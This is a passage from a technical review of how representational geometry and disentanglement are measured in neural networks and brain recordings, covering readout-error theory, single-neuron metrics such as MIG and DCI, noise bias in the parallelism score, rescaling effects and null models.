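A product of two concepts cannot be written as a weighted sum of them, so the interaction component ends up in H and the theory treats d as noise. In the running example, d is at right angles to a and b, so it affects neither f nor s, and with enough examples it does not raise the error. This is correct here because training and test inputs come from the same mixture of conditions. "Generalization" therefore refers to new inputs and new tasks, not to contexts missing from the training data, where the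 colour probe fails.

### What the theory predicts and what recordings show

Wakhloo and colleagues tested the formula on networks and recordings that violate its assumption of normally distributed data:

- **A pose-estimation network.** It locates 12 points on a mouse's body in photographs, which gives 24 latent variables. The formula was slightly biased, but its predictions explained 98.8% of the variance in the measured error across layers. Both f and s rose steadily from layer to layer.
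- **A small network trained on 500 tasks.** The error hardly changed between a linear step and the nonlinear step after it, but the geometry did. Each nonlinear step raised the dimension and lowered the neural–latent correlation, and each linear step did the reverse. Error rates alone would have missed this.
- **Monkey recordings.** The images varied in six properties, including size, position and angle. The formula predicted the readout error accurately in V4 and IT, and the clearest improvement in IT was in s, the separation from noise.

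In the 2024 analysis of the monkey data, the raw image pixels had a higher f than either brain area, but a readout of the pixels made more errors. Separate directions are of limited use if other variation lies along them.

The theory also yields the best possible code. If the latent variables are uncorrelated, it gives them orthogonal directions, however many training examples there are. If they are correlated, as body height and foot length are, it gives orthogonal directions to their principal components instead. The amount of training data changes only how strongly the code represents each variable. If latent variable i has variance ωᵢ, the best variance along its direction is proportional to

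ωᵢ / (2p·ωᵢ + π·Σω)

In this setting, variables with more variance are more informative about the answer to a random task. If two variables have variances of 4 and 1, the best code for very few examples gives the first four times as much variance as the second. The ratio falls to 3.0 for one example, 1.5 for ten and 1.06 for a hundred. (The formula is derived for many latent variables, so these figures only illustrate the trend.) When data is scarce, it is better to suppress the less informative variable, because its direction would mostly add noise, but with plenty of data it is better to represent both equally. As a result, f and the dimension rise with p, while the neural–latent correlation falls.

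Recordings from eight rats learning a maze partly followed this pattern. Over eight sessions, f rose steadily in both the prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus for latent variables describing the rat's position and velocity. The total dimension fell and then rose, while the correlation rose and then fell. Wakhloo and colleagues argue that the theory of optimal codes applies only after the fourth session, when the error had levelled off and all the trends matched the pattern. This is reasonable because an untrained animal's code is unlikely to be optimal, but they chose the cutoff after seeing the data. In The Transmitter's *Error equation predicts brain’s ability to generalize*, the neuroscientist Valeria Fascianelli questions whether the equation extends to tasks with hidden rules, in which the dimension may shrink with learning.

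### How much separation is enough

A probe can read two concepts separately even when their directions are not orthogonal. In the parallelogram, with a = (2, 0, 0) and b = (1, 1, 0), the weights (1, −1, 0) respond only to shape and the weights (0, 1, 0) only to colour. However, making a shape probe insensitive to colour reduces its margin from |a| to |a| sin θ, where θ is the angle between a and b. In this example, θ is 45 degrees, so the margin shrinks from 2 to 1.41, and with noise of σ = 1 the accuracy drops from 98% to 92%. At 10 degrees, only 17% of the margin would be left.

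A classifier trained on few examples may not find these weights. Lindsey and Issa simulated ten binary features and tilted the directions of two of them towards each other. The two features remained linearly separable, but support vector machines trained on a few noisy samples decoded them less accurately.

A difference-of-means readout never corrects for overlap, even with unlimited data. For that case, Wakhloo and colleagues' formula shows how small overlaps add up. Without noise and with directions of equal length, the error depends only on the number of latent variables and the typical cosine between them (the square root of the mean squared cosine):

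| Typical cosine | 10 variables | 100 variables | 1,000 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 3% | 9% | 24% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 25% | 40% |
| 0.3 | 23% | 40% | 47% |

These are averages over random tasks that involve all the variables. A task that depends on only one variable has the same error if that variable's direction has the same typical cosine with the others, because the readout still picks up a little of every other variable.

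Steering is more sensitive to overlap than probing. To turn a blue circle into a blue square in the parallelogram, we add 2a = (4, 0, 0), which moves the mean from (−3, −1, 0) to (1, −1, 0). A colour probe with weights (0, 1, 0) gives the same output before and after. But the output of a difference-of-means colour probe, with weights (1, 1, 0), goes from −4 to 0, so it no longer indicates that the object is blue. We could remove the part of the steering vector that lies along b, but that would change the output of the (0, 1, 0) probe. Later layers of the network might use colour in the way either probe does, and we usually don't know which. When a and b are orthogonal, both probes have the same weights, and adding 2a doesn't change their output.

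A small cosine between two concepts' directions is weak evidence that a network has learned to separate them, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are already nearly orthogonal. If we rotate the axes so that the first of two random unit vectors lies along one axis, the cosine is a single coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's N coordinates add up to 1, so each averages 1/N, and the typical cosine is 1/√N, or about 0.03 for N = 1,000. Similarly, a random 30-dimensional subspace of a 1,000-dimensional space contains about 3% of the variance along any given direction.

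Real activations often vary mainly in a few directions, which makes chance overlap larger. If they spread evenly over 20 dimensions, the typical cosine is 0.22. Uselis and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.32 between different concepts in an image encoder with random weights, compared with 0.09 to 0.12 in trained encoders. The trained encoders separate concepts better than the untrained one, but comparing them with random vectors would have led to the opposite conclusion. Even a cosine below every baseline is informative only if probes can decode both concepts, because a direction estimated from noise will also be nearly orthogonal to everything else.

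## Disentanglement metrics that look at single neurons

A family of metrics older than the parallelism score (PS) compares concepts with individual neurons. These metrics are meant to give high scores to representations in which each concept has its own neuron. Rotating the activation space can change their scores, but it does not change the PS.

These metrics come from work on *variational autoencoders* (VAEs). A VAE has an encoder, which compresses an image into a short list of values, and a decoder, which reconstructs the image from that list. Training also includes a penalty that pushes the values towards independent normal variables. *β-VAE* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2017) multiplied this penalty by a factor β greater than 1. Single values then often controlled single properties, such as the angle or the leg style of a chair. Having a concept lie along one axis matters because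 people can then adjust it like a slider. In these metrics, each value in the list counts as a neuron.

### The mutual information gap

The *entropy* H of a concept measures how uncertain its value is. The *mutual information* I between a neuron and a concept is the concept's entropy minus the entropy that remains once the neuron's value is known. A balanced binary concept has an entropy of 1 bit, so its mutual information with a neuron ranges from 0 bits, when the two are independent, to 1 bit, when the neuron's value always determines the concept's value.

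Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, built the *mutual information gap* (MIG) from this quantity. For each concept, one takes the neuron with the most information about it, subtracts the information in the second-best neuron, and divides by the concept's entropy. MIG is the average over the k concepts:

MIG = (1/k) · Σⱼ [I(best neuron; concept j) − I(second-best neuron; concept j)] / H(concept j)

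Suppose a layer has two noiseless neurons, equal to s and c, and the four conditions are equally common. The first neuron has 1 bit about shape and the second has none. For colour it is the other way round, so MIG is 1. Now rotate the activation space by 45 degrees. Apart from a scale factor, the neurons become s + c and s − c:

| Condition | s + c | s − c |
|---|---|---|
| red square | 2 | 0 |
| blue square | 0 | 2 |
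| red circle | 0 | −2 |
| blue circle | −2 | 0 |

If the first neuron is at 2 or −2, we know the shape. If it is at 0, as it is for half of the inputs, square and circle are equally likely. The neuron therefore carries half a bit of information about shape. Each neuron likewise carries half a bit about each concept, so both gaps are zero and MIG falls to 0. But the shape vector is (2, 2) for both red and blue objects, and the colour vector is (2, −2) for both shapes, so PS is still 1 for both concepts and their directions are still orthogonal.

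Much smaller rotations also reduce the gaps to zero. At most angles, each neuron takes a different value in each of the four conditions, so its value alone determines both concepts. In practice, researchers estimate mutual information by sorting each neuron's values into bins. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) describes a version with 10,000 inputs and 20 bins. With 20 equally wide bins, MIG in this example would jump from 1 to 0 at a rotation of about 3 degrees.

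Chen and colleagues subtract the second-best neuron's value partly to give rotated codes a low score. The subtraction also lowers the score when two neurons duplicate each other.

The metrics disagree in the opposite direction if we return to the unrotated pair and add a third neuron equal to s·c. This neuron is +1 as often as −1 among squares and among circles, so it carries no information about shape, and likewise none about colour. MIG therefore stays at 1, but PS falls to 0 for both concepts because the third neuron adds an interaction component equal in length to the effects of shape and colour.

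A weaker third neuron, g·s·c, gives a PS of (1 − g²)/(1 + g²), while MIG is 1 for any g. The running example, whose neurons are 2s, c and s·c, also has a MIG of 1, although its PS is 0.6 for shape and 0 for colour.

MIG can also be 1 when a single neuron encodes both concepts. Suppose one neuron equals 2s + c and the other is silent. The first neuron's value (3, 1, −1 or −3) determines both concepts, and the silent neuron has no mutual information with either, so MIG subtracts zero. *FAVAE* (2019) reports this problem in trained models. When a large β gathered all the factors in one latent variable, MIG became large, so the experiments excluded such cases. PS also fails to detect this overlap.

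### Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness

In *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, Eastwood and Williams (2018) use three scores, known together as DCI. They train a model to predict each concept from all the neurons, then measure how much each neuron contributes. The model can be a lasso (linear regression with a penalty that sets many weights to zero) or a random forest (an average of many decision trees). A neuron's importance is the absolute value of its weight in the lasso, or depends on how often the trees split on it in the random forest.

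For N neurons and k concepts, let Rᵢⱼ be the importance of neuron i for concept j, scaled so that the importances for each concept add up to 1.

- *Disentanglement* (D) is high if each neuron serves one concept. Divide Rᵢⱼ by the total importance of neuron i to get Pᵢⱼ. The neuron's score is Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_k Pᵢⱼ, which is 1 if it matters for a single concept and 0 if it matters equally for all. D is the average of these scores, weighted by ρᵢ = (1/k) Σⱼ Rᵢⱼ so that unused neurons don't count.
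- *Completeness* (C) is high if each concept relies on one neuron. The concept's score is Cⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ Rᵢⱼ log_N Rᵢⱼ, and C is the average over concepts.
- *Informativeness* (I) is 1 minus the prediction error, averaged over concepts. This is the convention of Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*; the 2018 version reports the error itself.

The example of the neuron 2s + c with an inactive second neuron shows why D and C need to be separate. With a random forest, C is 1 because each concept is predicted from one neuron, but D is 0 because the same neuron is used to predict both. With four neurons equal to s, s, c and c, D is 1 and C is 0.5 if the forest uses the copies equally. MIG is 0 for these four neurons, although each encodes only one concept.

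C also depends on the size of the layer, because its logarithm has base N. The rotated pair has a C of 0 on its own, but a C of 1 − log₁₀₀₀ 2 = 0.90 in a layer with 998 silent neurons. A high completeness score in a wide layer may therefore just mean that a small fraction of the layer's neurons encode the concept.

The choice of predictor also affects the DCI score, so a score is hard to interpret without the name of the predictor. Eastwood and Williams compared four models on pictures of a teapot that varied in two viewing angles and three colour values. Principal component analysis had a D of 0.29 with the lasso and 0.50 with random forests. For the β-VAE, the scores were 0.66 and 0.90.

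### BetaVAE, FactorVAE and SAP scores

To compute the BetaVAE score, Higgins and colleagues draw pairs of inputs that share the value of one concept and average the absolute differences in activations across the pairs. The score is the accuracy of a linear classifier that predicts the shared concept from these averages.

Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, found that this classifier can reach 100% accuracy when the network has disentangled all but one of the concepts, because the classifier can identify the last one by elimination. Their β-VAE captured position and size but ignored orientation, and still got a perfect score. To compute their own FactorVAE score, they hold one concept fixed and find the neuron that varies least relative to its usual spread. A majority vote over many trials then links neurons to concepts.

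Like MIG, the SAP score (separated attribute predictability) takes the gap between the two highest neuron scores, but it scores each neuron by how well that neuron alone predicts the concept, for example by the share of variance explained (R²).

All of these can be worked out for the noiseless examples, here with a linear predictor for DCI and R² for SAP:

| Metric | s and c | Rotated by 30° | Rotated by 45° | s, c and s·c |
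|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIG | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D and C (each) | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| I | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| BetaVAE, FactorVAE | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| SAP | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| PS | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

BetaVAE and FactorVAE need only a consistent difference between the neurons, so a 30-degree rotation doesn't affect them. At 45 degrees, both neurons vary equally whichever concept is fixed, so the scores drop to chance. Adding the product neuron doesn't change any of the single-neuron metrics.

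### Counterexamples from 2019 and a dispute about rotation

Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019), in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, checked whether each metric gives high scores to all codes with the property it targets and low scores to all codes without it. They found counterexamples for every metric except MIG. In the table, z₁ and z₂ are continuous properties of the input:

| Metric | Constructed code | Score should be | Score |
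|---|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE | three neurons, each copying one of two properties at random | low | 0.997 |
| FactorVAE | three neurons, each a sum of all three properties with weights from 0.4 to 0.6 | low | 1 |
| D | 11 neurons with importance 0.8 for one property and 0.02 for each of the others | high | 0.6 |
| D | one pure neuron and one that carries almost nothing | low | 0.957 |
| SAP | z₁¹⁵ and z₂¹⁵ | high | 0.32 |
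| SAP | z₁, z₂ and z₁²⁵ + z₂²⁵ | low | 0.98 |

The FactorVAE result is the most damaging, because the neurons are almost copies of one another. The second result for D is less serious, since informativeness would show that one property is nearly missing. The low SAP score for z₁¹⁵ can't occur with binary concepts, because s¹⁵ equals s. MIG passes only because it targets whether each concept is encoded in one neuron, and the neuron 2s + c meets that criterion for both concepts.

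Sepliarskaia and colleagues count a mixture such as s + c as entangled, so they consider a low score correct. In their review *Measuring Disentanglement* (2022, first version 2020), Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues argue instead that a rotated copy of a perfectly disentangled code keeps its factors independent, so a good metric should recognise it "from the right 'point-of-view'". They offered this as a thought experiment and did not test it. But the metric they recommend overall, DCI with random forests, also penalises rotation.

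Eastwood and Williams had already acknowledged part of the problem in 2018. They wrote that if the data determine the underlying properties only up to a rotation, informativeness remains valid but D and C do not, because D and C depend on an arbitrary choice of axes.

In the review, Carbonneau and colleagues also tested for other weaknesses, using codes built by formula so that they knew the correct answer. When they spread each of eight factors evenly over two neurons, the BetaVAE score stayed perfect. When they stored angles as a sine and a cosine, which avoids a jump at 360 degrees, MIG fell to 0. They also trained β-VAEs with 36 settings on two image collections and ranked the results by each metric. The rankings often agreed only weakly, and some were reversed, so the choice of metric could decide which model looked best.

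Eastwood and colleagues returned to rotation in 2022, pointing out that an evenly mixed linear code has the worst possible D even though a linear probe can recover every factor from it perfectly. They left D unchanged and added a score called *explicitness* (E). To compute E, one trains a series of increasingly powerful probes and plots their error. E is 1 if the simplest probe does as well as any other, and it falls as the area between the error curve and a horizontal line through its lowest point grows.

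If the simplest probe is linear, the rotated pair has I = E = 1 and D = 0, which correctly describes a code that is easy to read but not aligned with the neurons. But the code s, c, s·c also has I = E = 1, so explicitness doesn't reveal an interaction either.

### Information held jointly by several neurons

MIG doesn't detect the product neuron because it considers neurons one at a time. Neither the second nor the third neuron alone contains information about shape, but together they determine it, since c times s·c is s.

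Tokui and Sato (2021), in *Disentanglement Analysis with Partial Information Decomposition*, divide the information about a concept into three kinds: *unique* to one neuron, *redundant* (available both from that neuron and from the rest), and *synergistic* (available only from the neuron and the rest together). Their metric, UniBound, replaces the second-best neuron in MIG with all the other neurons combined:

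UniBound = (1/k) · Σⱼ maxᵢ [I(neuron i; concept j) − I(all other neurons; concept j)]₊ / H(concept j)

The subscript + means that negative differences count as zero. To test the metric, Tokui and Sato appended a rotated, noisy copy of a disentangled code to the original. In a toy model with five factors, strengthening the copy lowered MIG by less than 10% but reduced UniBound to 0. In trained VAEs, the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores did not detect the copy, MIG fell slightly and UniBound fell sharply. UniBound also changed the comparison between real models. On one set of images, the FactorVAE model had a higher MIG than β-VAE but a low UniBound, because it stored the same information in several places.

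UniBound is 0 for the neurons s, c and s·c, as it should be. But it is also 0 for the four neurons s, c, s + c and s − c, where there is no interaction and PS is 1, so it doesn't distinguish harmless duplication from a direction that changes with context. Without noise, even a very weak product neuron makes UniBound 0, whereas PS hardly changes.

Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, identified the same gap, using "exclusive or" as their example, which in ±1 notation is a product. They also objected that existing metrics can assign two concepts to the same neuron. Their method first gives every concept a different neuron, choosing the assignment with the most total information, and then computes two scores:

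- *Single-neuron classification* (SNC) is the accuracy of predicting the concept from its own neuron, adjusted for chance.
- *Neuron knockout* (NK) is the drop in a small neural network's accuracy when it loses that neuron and has to use the others.

For the pair s and c, knockout lowers accuracy by 50 percentage points, because the remaining neuron doesn't help predict the missing concept. The drop is 25 points after the 45-degree rotation and zero when the product neuron is present.

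In a β-VAE trained on images of coloured 3D shapes, SNC averaged 20%, a linear classifier on all the neurons reached 79%, and a small neural network reached 99.8%. Knockout lowered accuracy by only 8 points. Mahon and colleagues conclude that the information is spread over many neurons in a nonlinear way. Some of the encoding is nonlinear, but most of the improvement over a single neuron came from the linear classifier, and a rotation of the representation could produce that part.

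Their best argument for single-neuron scores is a test on combinations left out of training. They trained VAEs without one combination of shape and size, then checked whether a classifier could recognise it from the encodings. Accuracy was often no better than chance. Across models and datasets, accuracy correlated most strongly with SNC (0.85), followed by NK (0.72), MIG (0.57), D (0.46) and SAP (0.31). But on two of the three datasets almost every model failed, so part of the correlation may reflect differences between datasets. On the third dataset alone, SNC (0.85) was only slightly ahead of C (0.82) and MIG (0.80). The comparison did not include PS or any other measure unaffected by rotation.

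### When the axes matter

A set of axes is *privileged* if the network or its users treat each coordinate separately. A rotation then matters. In the rotated pair, a blue circle is (−2, 0), and setting the first neuron to 2 changes both concepts, giving a red square at (2, 0). Changing only the shape requires changing both neurons by the right amounts.

Mahon and colleagues add that if any group of neurons may represent a concept, the number of groups to search grows exponentially with the number of neurons. They acknowledge, however, that a concept stored in one neuron is lost if that neuron fails, while a distributed code can survive the loss.

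The strongest current case for metrics that look at single neurons is the *sparse autoencoder*, which converts a language model's activations into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active for any input. Researchers label and edit these features individually. *Bridging Compositional and Distributional Semantics* (Zhang, Carvalho and Freitas, 2025), a survey of autoencoders for language, says that their sparse, axis-aligned features make interpretation and local control easier. It also warns that the features may not match the concepts a user needs, because training uses no labels. MIG or DCI can measure that match, and a rotation that mixed the features should lower the score.

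D is usually better than MIG for this purpose. Two features that both track "square" and nothing else are easy to label, but they reduce the MIG for shape to 0. An ordinary layer with thousands of neurons is likely to contain such near-duplicates, so a low MIG is weak evidence about whether its neurons mix concepts.

A perfect single-neuron score is not enough even for editing. With neurons s, c and s·c, a blue circle is represented as (−1, −1, 1). Switching the first neuron to 1 gives (1, −1, 1), but a real blue square is (1, −1, −1). No input produces the edited combination, and any later layer that uses the third neuron still gets the value for a blue circle.

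## Noise, rescaling and chance levels

The parallelism score (PS) depends on how many inputs we measure and how we scale the activations, but rotating the activation space does not change it. In the running example, where shape has a true score of 0.6, either a small sample or a routine rescaling can lower the score to about 0.2.

### Why small samples lower the score

We estimate the condition means from a sample of inputs, so we never know them exactly. A trained network normally gives the same activations for the same input, so the "noise" is the variation in activations between inputs of the same condition, such as red squares of different sizes. In brain recordings, responses to the same stimulus also vary.

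Suppose the three neurons of the running example belong to a layer of 1,000, and the other 997 do not respond to shape or colour. Every neuron's activation varies independently around its condition mean with a standard deviation of 1, and we have 50 inputs per condition.

1. The average of 50 inputs has an error variance of 1/50 = 0.02 in each neuron.
2. A difference vector subtracts one average from another, so its error variance is 0.04 in each neuron.
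3. Over 1,000 neurons, this adds 40 to the expected squared length, which rises from 20 to 60.
4. The red and blue shape vectors come from different inputs, so their errors are independent, and the expected dot product stays at 12.

The score is therefore about 12/60 = 0.2 instead of 12/20 = 0.6. The errors lengthen both vectors without aligning them.

For two difference vectors u and w with expected squared errors eᵤ and e_w, the general relation is approximately

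measured score ≈ true score × √[ |u|²/(|u|² + eᵤ) · |w|²/(|w|² + e_w) ]

Diedrichsen and Shahbazi (2024), in *Bayesian inference for correlations between brain activity patters*, give the same formula for brain scans and trace it to Charles Spearman's work of 1904. The bias shrinks slowly as the sample grows:

| Inputs per condition | Added squared length | Measured shape score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 0.05 |
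| 50 | 40 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.57 |

With 50 inputs per condition, the standard deviation of the measured score is only about 0.03, so repeating the measurement with new samples gives values near 0.2 again and does not reveal the problem.

The bias is larger for concepts with weaker effects. If d were zero, shape and colour would both have a true score of 1, but with 50 inputs per condition the measured scores would be 16/56 = 0.29 for shape and 4/44 = 0.09 for colour. A difference between two concepts, layers or brain areas may therefore reflect only a difference in signal strength. A score below 1 is also poor evidence of an interaction. Diedrichsen, Fu and colleagues, in *Testing hypotheses about correlations between brain activation patterns*, make this criticism of brain-imaging studies that report "overlapping, yet partly distinct" patterns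 for two conditions.

Noise can also raise the score if the two contexts share it. Suppose we photograph 50 squares and 50 circles and recolour each picture to get a red and a blue version. If size and position affect the activations equally in both colours, the red and blue shape vectors contain the same errors. The dot product then also gains 40, and the shape score becomes 52/60 = 0.87. To measure shape, we should use different pictures for the two colours. Recolouring the same pictures helps when we measure colour, because size and position cancel when we subtract the blue version of a picture from the red one.

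Brain scans have a similar problem when researchers measure some conditions close together in time. *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues, 2020) simulated noise-only data with a correlation of 0.15 between neighbouring conditions. Given two candidate arrangements of the conditions, a standard analysis chose the same one in about 77% of the simulations.

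### Estimating the lengths from independent halves

The squared length of a measured vector is too large because it multiplies each error by itself. To avoid this, we can divide the inputs of every condition into two halves and compute each difference vector twice. The errors in the two versions, u₁ and u₂, are independent, so the expected value of u₁·u₂ is the true |u|². The corrected score is

corrected score = u·w / √[(u₁·u₂)(w₁·w₂)]

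where u and w come from all the data. In the example, the expected values give 12/√(20 × 20) = 0.6.

We can also use more than two parts and average the dot products over all pairs of different parts. Diedrichsen and colleagues show that avoiding the bias makes the estimated squared length more variable. When the true length is zero, its variance is M/(M − 1) times that of the uncorrected estimate, where M is the number of parts. This factor is 2 for two parts and 1.02 for 50. If the inputs are independent, each input can be its own part. This is equivalent to subtracting the estimated error variance (here about 40) from the measured squared length. In brain recordings, the parts should be separate runs, because trials within a run may share noise.

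The same idea works for other geometric measures. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) corrects a measure of dimension by multiplying responses from two trials with the same stimuli and neurons.

Another version of the correction divides the measured cosine by a ceiling. *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata* compares the direction that separates two types of trial at different stages of training. It splits each stage's trials in half at random and correlates the directions computed from the two halves. The ceiling for a pair of stages is the square root of the product of their correlations.

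With this method, the cosine in the numerator must also come from half the data. In our example, with halves of 25 inputs, noise adds 80 to each squared length, so the ceiling is 20/100 = 0.2. The cosine between a red half and a blue half is 12/100 = 0.12, and dividing it by the ceiling gives the correct 0.6. Dividing the full-data score of 0.2 by the same ceiling would wrongly give 1.

Some studies split the neurons instead of the inputs. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* does this for a quantity that has one value per input and can be computed from either half of the neurons. Splitting the neurons would not work for the parallelism score, because difference vectors from separate sets of neurons share no coordinates.

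### When the correction fails

With 10 inputs per condition, the estimate of |u|² from two halves averages 20 but has a standard deviation of 13. It is negative about 7% of the time, which makes the score undefined or meaningless. Treating every input as its own part reduces the rate of negative estimates to about 3%. Small positive estimates can also inflate the score. For example, if the two squared lengths are estimated as 2 and 20, the score is 12/√40 = 1.9.

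Diedrichsen and Shahbazi found the same problems in simulated brain scans with a weak signal. Negative estimates would often force researchers to exclude participants, the remaining values varied widely, and some bias persisted even though the estimates of the lengths were unbiased. (A ratio of unbiased estimates is not generally unbiased.)

*Sound feature representations decorrelate across the mouse auditory pathway* uses a similar correction and clips the results to the range from −1 to 1. Clipping removes impossible values but not the bias. Diedrichsen and Shahbazi show that the clipped estimate equals the maximum-likelihood estimate and is still substantially biased at noise levels typical of brain scans.

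They recommend estimating a probability distribution for the true correlation instead. At most of the noise levels they tested, their 95% interval contained the true correlation about 95% of the time. A related method in the PCM toolbox's *PCM correlation models* calculates the likelihood of the data under each of a range of fixed correlations. For artificial networks, running more inputs is usually easier.

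If there are many contexts, we can also divide the average dot product by the average corrected squared length, so that the errors partly cancel before the division. This gives the unscaled version of the score.

If we only want to know whether there is an interaction, we don't need the division. We can estimate d from each half of the data and take the dot product of the two estimates, which has expected value |d|². In the running example, with 50 inputs per condition, this dot product averages 1. Without an interaction it would average 0, with a standard deviation of 0.32, so we would usually detect the interaction even though the uncorrected PS is far too low.

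### Scores depend on the choice of coordinates

More data does not help with the dependence on scaling. An invertible linear map preserves a score of exactly 1 but can change intermediate scores, and real data almost never give exactly 1. For example, multiplying the third neuron by g changes the shape score to (4 − g²)/(4 + g²):

| Factor g | Shape score |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 |
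| 1 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0 |
| 10 | −0.92 |

Angles between concepts change too. For example, subtracting the second coordinate from the first turns the parallelogram with sides a = (2, 0, 0) and b = (1, 1, 0) into a rectangle, and the cosine between shape and colour drops from 0.71 to 0.

The score can change only by a limited amount if the matrix stretches all directions by similar amounts. If the largest stretch is twice the smallest, a score of 0.9 can fall as low as 0.65. If it is ten times the smallest, even a score of 0.98 can fall to about 0.

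Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, argues that a network's function often does not determine these coordinates. If the next layer multiplies the activations by a weight matrix W, we can replace the activations h with Dh and the weights with WD⁻¹, and the output stays the same. Physicists call this kind of freedom in the description a *gauge freedom*. The cosine in the new coordinates equals

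uᵀGw / √[(uᵀGu)(wᵀGw)], with G = DᵀD

in the old ones. The ordinary cosine is the special case in which G is the identity matrix, so using it means choosing one way of measuring angles among many.

Cain tested this on two small image classifiers by inserting such a matrix before the final layer. The predictions stayed the same, but the cosines between activation vectors changed by 0.13 on average in one network and 0.05 in the other. In both networks, the sets of ten nearest neighbours before and after the insertion overlapped by only about 72%. The same algebra applies to difference vectors.

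The argument is strongest when the next step is linear. If a layer sets negative activations to zero, the next layer cannot generally undo a mixture of neurons, although it can still undo a positive rescaling of each one. The freedom also differs between parts of a language model. An attention head compares "query" and "key" vectors by their dot product. Yao and colleagues point out that transforming the queries by any invertible matrix leaves these dot products unchanged if the keys are transformed by its inverse transpose. This can change cosines among the keys but does not affect the *residual stream*, the main vector that passes from layer to layer. A parallelism score is therefore harder to interpret for keys than for the residual stream.

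Training produces one particular set of weights, and Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of those weights is a fact about the network. But they say that anyone who draws a more general conclusion should first show that the geometry is stable across training runs. This seems right, because a PS of 0.6 describes one network in stated coordinates, and another network that computes the same function may have a different score.

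### Z-scoring, whitening and dominant neurons

Researchers often rescale activations before measuring disentanglement. Bernardi and colleagues *z-score* each neuron, which means subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation across all trials, so that neurons with highly variable firing do not dominate. Only the division affects difference vectors. In the running example with σ = 1, the variances of the three neurons are 5, 2 and 2. Z-scoring shrinks |a|² from 4 to 0.8 and |d|² from 1 to 0.5, so the shape score falls from 0.6 to 0.3/1.3 ≈ 0.23.

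Z-scoring also makes the score depend on the neuron axes. If we first rotate the activation space by 45 degrees in the plane of the first and third neurons, both neurons have a variance of 3.5. Z-scoring then shrinks a and d equally, and the score stays at 0.6.

*Whitening* also removes the correlations between neurons, so that the activations vary equally in every direction. Its effect depends on which variation we equalize. Whitening with the covariance of the four condition means, weighted equally, is useless for our purpose. That covariance is aaᵀ + bbᵀ + ddᵀ. Whitening turns it into an identity matrix on the space the three vectors span, so if they are linearly independent, they become perpendicular vectors of equal length. Shape and colour then both score 0, and their effects are orthogonal, however short d was originally.

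Whitening with the within-condition covariance avoids this. It gives less weight to noisy directions and makes distances between means reflect how easily a classifier can separate the conditions. It changes nothing in the running example because the noise is already equal in all directions.

The choice of scale is especially important for language models. Cain cites work by Ethayarajh showing that a few dominant directions strongly influence the cosines between a model's word representations. A large constant value in one neuron does not affect the PS, but a large value that varies does. Suppose a fourth neuron differs by 20 between squares and circles in both colours. This neuron alone raises the shape score from 0.6 to 412/420 = 0.98, or lowers it to −388/420 = −0.92 if the difference reverses between red and blue.

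Such a neuron can also add a lot of noise. With a standard deviation of 20 and 50 inputs per condition, it adds 16 to each squared length, as much as 400 ordinary neurons. The score is therefore worth computing both with and without the few highest-variance neurons.

### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues choose their way of measuring angles according to the meaning of the concepts. Their *causal inner product* is one in which causally separable concepts, such as gender and the choice between English and French, are perpendicular. To find one without labelling many concepts, they assume that if we pick a word at random from the vocabulary, knowing one such concept tells us little about another. This leads them to

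⟨u, w⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ w

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors of all words in the vocabulary. Using this formula is equivalent to whitening those vectors and then taking ordinary dot products.

The choice of inner product is not unique. An inner product in N dimensions has N(N + 1)/2 free parameters, and requiring the concepts to be perpendicular fixes only N(N − 1)/2 of them. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing the remaining N and use the simplest option. Later work, including *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), still uses their inner product.

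With this inner product, most of the 27 concepts they tested in LLaMA-2 were nearly perpendicular. The main exceptions were groups of related concepts, such as those about verbs. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that almost any set of concepts would give this result, because whitening spreads the word vectors out as evenly as possible and vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway.

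Golechha and colleagues applied the method of a follow-up paper by Park's group to concepts that should not give perpendicular directions. Words for joy were nearly perpendicular to the direction for sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Made-up categories of unrelated words, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", also gave perpendicular directions, as did random, untrained word vectors.

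This is a strong objection to treating near-perpendicular concepts as a discovery about the model, but it does not apply in the same way to parallelism within a concept. If whitening made all word vectors perpendicular and equally long, "queen" minus "king" would be perpendicular to "woman" minus "man", and the PS would be 0. Whitening alone therefore cannot explain Park and colleagues' finding that such differences point in a common direction more than the differences between 100,000 random word pairs do.

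### What counts as chance

Deciding whether a score is higher than expected requires a *null model*, which shows what scores would look like without the structure in question. Bernardi and colleagues use two. An untrained network is a third baseline, which tests a different explanation:

| Baseline | What it keeps | What a clearly higher score argues against |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled condition labels | each neuron's overall distribution of activity | the activity does not depend on the condition |
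| Random condition means | the total variance of the means and the shape of the noise | the network distinguishes the conditions but arranges them at random |
| Untrained network | the inputs and the architecture | the structure comes from the inputs and architecture alone |

For the first null model, Bernardi and colleagues randomly reassign the trials to conditions, separately for each neuron, and recompute the score. The difference vectors then contain only sampling noise. They do this 1,000 times for the PS and mark two standard deviations around the average.

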